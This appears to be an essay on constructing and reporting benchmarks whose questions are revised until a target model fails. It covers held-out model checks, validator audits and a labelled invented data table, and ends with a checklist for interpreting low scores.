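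There is also strong evidence of real progress outside the exam. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Nobody could have trained a model on answers to problems that were still unsolved. Mathematics is one of the main subjects in Humanity's Last Exam, so we expect some of this ability to show up in the scores.

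The exam measures more than mathematical ability, though. In the September comparison with tools, GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% was the lowest score listed, almost 8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Scores also depend on specialist knowledge from dozens of subjects, and a single percentage doesn't show how much each contributes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test. Its main index instead uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge.

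The rise from single digits to more than 50% is therefore probably mostly real progress, though it is uncertain how much training towards the test contributed. Even so, the early scores did not measure how much academic knowledge models had. Leading models were already doing very well on MMLU's easier academic questions at the time, although MMLU scores do not measure this either.

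## How should such a benchmark be built and reported?

The best way to build a benchmark depends on whether it is meant to find a model's failures, produce training data, compare models or estimate how well a model performs a task. Revising questions until a model fails is a good way to find failures, but on its own it is a poor way to estimate ability.

### Start with the purpose

A developer looking for failures doesn't need a representative sample. If a writer finds that a model miscounts days when a library is closed on Mondays, the developer can investigate that weakness whether it affects 1% of calendar questions or 30%. Bowman rejects these collections as test sets but considers them promising for analysing models and producing training data. Bowman also suggests using the failures to decide what a conventional test should cover. After finding the library failure, for example, the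 organisers might add a random sample of ordinary questions about opening days.

The case for training data is less clear. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analyse a project in which developers repeatedly train a model, writers collect its errors, and the organisers add these to the training data. Suppose developers can always reduce the error rate on the current data to ε, but no further. If the initial data is similar enough to the real task, a majority vote of the models from the first three rounds has an error rate on the order of ε². If ε is 10%, that is around 1%, ignoring a constant factor. Further rounds may not help, because later models can fail on cases that earlier ones handled well. The proof shows only that progress stalls on some tasks, but organisers shouldn't assume that ten rounds will produce better training data than three.

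Moritz Hardt considers comparing models the main scientific use of benchmarks. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that rankings usually carry over from one dataset to another, while accuracy figures don't, even between similar datasets. Hardt's group tested this with ImageNot, a set of images that differs as much as possible from ImageNet. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that popular image models ranked in exactly the same order on both. The group also proved that wrong labels don't necessarily change a ranking.

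These results are less reassuring if organisers select items because models fail them. Nobody put an image in ImageNot because a particular model got it wrong, so no model had a special disadvantage. Shirali and colleagues also show that if some labels are wrong, selecting the items a model gets wrong raises the proportion that are mislabelled. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". For this kind of benchmark, organisers have to fix most of the problems during construction.

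To estimate a model's ability, organisers need questions chosen without using any model's answers. They can collect these in the same project at little extra cost.

### Before writers see the model

The organisers should first define the skill and decide how many questions to collect on each part. A calendar benchmark might need 400 questions on plain due dates, 300 on opening days, 200 on time zones and 100 on leap years. Without fixed numbers, writers will avoid whatever the model does well, as they did with "when" questions in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. The plan also defines the population of questions that a score is supposed to represent.

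The benchmark's builders should then set aside a random sample of first drafts, perhaps one in five, and never screen them against a model. Ideally, they should choose these drafts after the writer submits them but before the model answers, because writers might put less effort into drafts they knew would skip the screening. The sampled drafts should go through the same validation as the rest. They may still be a little harder than ordinary questions, because the writers expect to face a model, so a careful project would also ask a few people to write questions with no model involved.

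### While writers revise

The project should save every version of a question, every model answer and every change to the reference answer. This takes almost no effort during collection, and organisers can't recreate the record later. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, but the program did not save how often the model got each question right. Other researchers can see which questions were kept but can't exactly reproduce the selection. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) selected difficult questions about everyday life in Taiwan and published the difficulty of every item and the date and membership of its group of models. Anyone can therefore make a new selection with newer models.

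The organisers also need to set a limit on revisions in advance and apply it to everyone. Without one, readers can't interpret the success rate, and persistent writers have more chances to introduce a mistake. Five versions, the limit in *AdversaBench*, is a reasonable choice. Questions that the model still answers correctly at the limit should stay in the published data, labelled as such, since they show what the model can do.

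When the model answers a revised question incorrectly, the organisers should test the model on it several more times before accepting the question. Suppose they require at least six failures in eight further tries. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time would have a one-in-ten chance of being accepted after a single try, but would almost never meet this requirement. A question that the model answers correctly only 10% of the time would meet it 96% of the time.

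The answers used for selection should not count towards the published score. To choose its benchmarks, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of how model updates affect individual questions, ran each trial question ten times on three models, then left all those answers out of the main analysis.

### Before a question is accepted

If a model fails a question repeatedly, the failure is unlikely to be due to chance, but a wrong answer key will also produce repeated failures. Validators should therefore check the question after the re-run, without seeing the model's answer or knowing whether it failed. Bowman notes that common interfaces make it easy to accidentally settle a subjective question against the target model, so writers should commit to a reference answer before the model responds.

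Mixing in the unscreened drafts helps hide which questions defeated the model. It also gives the organisers a normal rejection rate for comparison. In Wallace and colleagues' 20-round experiment, the researchers discarded sentences because checkers disagreed slightly more often when the writers worked against a model. If a project rejects 4% of its unscreened drafts but 20% of its revised questions, the revision process is producing faulty items.

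Organisers should test the validators too. Huang and colleagues at first used three AI judges and accepted a question only if all three approved it. Two of the judges approved 99% and 92% of the questions, while the third approved 36%, so in practice the third judge made the decisions. Huang and colleagues then tested ten candidate judges on questions with deliberate errors and replaced the panel. A project with human validators could run a similar test by planting 20 wrong answer keys. If the validators catch 16, they have probably missed at least a fifth of the real errors, since real errors tend to be harder to notice than planted ones.

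Rereading some of the accepted questions is also worthwhile. For a separate benchmark based on Taiwan's national examinations, Huang and colleagues filtered out 6,113 questions that depended on a missing picture. They had checked the filter for wrongly deleted questions, but this check could not reveal faulty questions that the filter had missed. A second review found another 2,180 faulty questions, most of them also missing a picture.

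### Models that take no part

The benchmark should be tested on some models that had no role in building it, including at least one stronger than the target. Ovcharov's filter shows why. It was meant to remove multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. Before filtering, Haiku got 38.3% right this way, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov showed it the options in eight random orders and removed every question it got right at least five times. On the 8,128 questions left, Haiku scored only 20.4% without seeing the question, so the filter seemed to have worked. But GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same test.

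Ovcharov tested 18 held-out models and adjusted for their bias toward certain option positions. Four still did much better than guessing, while the others did slightly better at most. A team that held out only weaker models would have concluded that the filter worked.

Organisers with few models to spare can select the questions with all but one model, test that model on them, and repeat this for each model in turn. Huang and colleagues started with 2,665 questions and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh, leaving out a different model each time. The left-out models scored between 8 and 15 points lower than on the full set. Huang and colleagues report that the ranking was unchanged, although two models less than a point apart swapped places.

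The same data let us calculate how much taking part in the selection lowered each model's score. Llama 3.3 scored 52.9% when left out of the selection and 46.9% when included, because 191 of the 1,696 questions were there only because Llama had failed them. Mistral Large was the only model to fail 17 of the questions, and its score fell by less than a point. The published scores match what we would get by reusing the selection answers, so neither model could score on the questions that only its own failures had added. This affects comparisons with models that took no part in the selection. Qwen3.8-27B, which is one of these, ties with gemma-4-31B at 59.0%, but gemma-4 scores 61.3% when it is left out too.

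A check that takes more work is to build a second set with different models. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses language models to generate tests of secure programming, did this with 40 extra tasks. Models ranked similarly on the two sets (correlation above 0.9), and those used in construction had no systematic advantage or disadvantage compared with neutral ones.

### A reporting table

The table below describes an invented project. Its writers drafted 1,000 calendar questions, and the organisers set aside 200 at random. Writers could revise each of the other 800 up to three times. The target model repeatedly failed 372 of them, and the other 428 reached the revision limit. All model scores come from new answers. The specialists played no part in validation and did not see the answer key.

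| Invented data | Questions | Rejected by validators | Kept | Target model | Held-out model | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts, never screened | 200 | 4% | 192 | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| Defeated the target with no revisions | 160 | 10% | 144 | 20% | 36% | 86% |
| After one revision | 96 | 13% | 84 | 18% | 32% | 85% |
| After two revisions | 68 | 18% | 56 | 16% | 80% | 89% |
| After three revisions | 48 | 42% | 28 | 7% | 18% | 54% |
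| Final set (the four rows above) | 372 | 16% | 312 | 18% | 41% | 83% |

If the project published only the final set, readers would see that the target model gets 18% of calendar questions right, but not that it gets 80% of the unscreened drafts right. The 80% figure is a much better estimate of how the model handles the kinds of question in the plan. Readers would also see the held-out model 23 points ahead, although the two models are practically tied on the first drafts.

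The questions that needed no revision or one revision seem generally difficult. The held-out model had no influence on their selection, yet its score falls from 78% to 36% and 32%. Specialists still get about 85% right, so most of the questions must be sound.

The questions with two revisions seem more likely to have exposed a specific weakness in the target. The held-out model scores 80% on them, about the same as on the first drafts, and specialists do equally well. The writers may have found, for instance, that the target fails to account for Monday closures. To find out how far the weakness extends, the organisers could test the target on 50 new, ordinary questions about closing days. A second held-out model would also help, because the first might be unusually good at this skill.

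After three revisions, the specialists and both models do badly. Validators rejected 42% of these questions, and specialists agree with the answer key on only 54% of the rest, which suggests that many faulty items remain. Very hard questions can produce similar scores, so the organisers should look at the answers that differ from the key. If the specialists and both models agree on one of these answers, the key is probably wrong. If the specialists split between two answers, the question may be ambiguous. There are only 28 questions, so the organisers can reread them all.

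A report should also state the date and the exact models, because a difficulty level soon becomes outdated. Huang and colleagues froze their group of models on 24 August 2026, when its scores ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on their leaderboard had scored above that range, and the best had reached 91.6%. The benchmark still separated models well, but it was no longer difficult for the best models.

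Readers also need to know how the grader extracts answers and how many it can't read, because a low score can come from formatting alone. Huang and colleagues found that the same model scored 20.8% on a civics test when a program searched its free-form responses for an option letter, and 93.9% when the model had to put its answers in a box.

### Alternatives and their costs

The most direct alternative is to write difficult questions without using a model. Bowman recommends deciding which skills and subjects matter, hiring careful people to collect a representative sample, and validating it thoroughly. This is slow, but the test sets can be fairly small because a benchmark no longer needs to come with a large training set. Small test sets make it harder to compare models with similar scores, however.

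Suitable questions are also getting harder to find. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual approach of using text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can complete in several hours is obsolete. Epoch AI suggests giving up one of these conditions, for example by using tasks that are longer or harder to grade. Either change would make each item more expensive.

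Another option is to write questions that people in a hurry get wrong. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to produce multiple-choice questions about articles of up to 6,000 words. Five people answered each question after only 40 seconds with the article, which they could search for keywords. Three or five others answered it after reading the whole article with no time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong but the careful readers got it right, the question counted as hard and the writer earned a bonus.

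The finished dataset has 6,737 questions, about half of them hard. A new group of readers got 97.0% of the easier questions right and 89.1% of the hard ones, so the hard questions were demanding but mostly fair. The cost was $9.10 per question, including questions that the researchers later discarded. Pang and colleagues considered using a model as the opponent, but models did so badly at the time that their answers would have given writers little guidance. They also wanted the benchmark to remain useful for many models.

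This method doesn't put any particular model at a disadvantage. On the leaderboard for NYU MLL's *QuALITY*, last updated in September 2024, the 15 models rank in the same order on the full test set and the hard questions, except for two that are 0.1 points apart on the hard ones. Some agreement is inevitable because the hard questions make up half of the full set. Models also did worse on the hard questions. For example, a system based on GPT-4o got 77.3% of them right and about 89% of the others.

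It is less clear that hurried readers can stand in for current models, which can process a whole article in seconds. The method also left in questions that can be answered without the article. One model scored 43.3% without the text, compared with 25% for guessing. Running a model on the questions alone would have been an easy additional check.

QuALITY still depends on people who can find the right answer. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose Critique-Resilient Benchmarking for problems that are too hard for people to solve or check in full. An answer counts as correct unless an opponent can demonstrate a specific error, for example with a counterexample or by identifying a false step in a proof.

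One model writes a question and its own answer. If a second model shows that this answer is wrong or the question is flawed, the question is discarded. Otherwise, the second model submits an answer, and the first must accept it or point to an error. After a short debate, a panel of other models votes on the alleged error. If the vote isn't unanimous, people decide. They only need to judge the disputed step, which they may be able to do even if they couldn't check the entire proof.

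Marro and colleagues tried this with eight models and 352 questions from 44 areas of mathematics. Each model answered the questions written by the other seven, so no single model was the target throughout. The resulting ranking correlated with results from three mathematics competitions at 0.82 to 0.85. This is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and almost any reasonable mathematics test would rank those two correctly. The four strongest models had similar scores.

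The experiment took about $2,300 in model fees and 90 hours of work by people with advanced degrees, or roughly $6.50 and 15 minutes per question. A more serious limitation is that if the question's author has the same misconception as the model answering it, nobody challenges the answer and it counts as correct. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that a future critic may refute an answer accepted today. The method also needs subjects in which people can identify specific errors, so it suits mathematics and programming better than literary criticism.

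### Checklist for a low score

Someone who reads that a leading model scored 18% on a new benchmark can ask:

- Did the question writers work against this model or a close relative? If so, its rank is not a fair comparison with other models.
- How did the model do on similar questions that nobody screened? Without that figure, the 18% is not an estimate of its general ability.
- How many versions could writers submit, and how many did they usually need?
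- Did the organisers run the model again after selecting the questions, or reuse the answers that got the questions accepted?
- How well did knowledgeable people do without seeing the answer key?
- What share of the accepted questions did an independent audit find faulty?
- When did the test take place, and have newer models already done much better?
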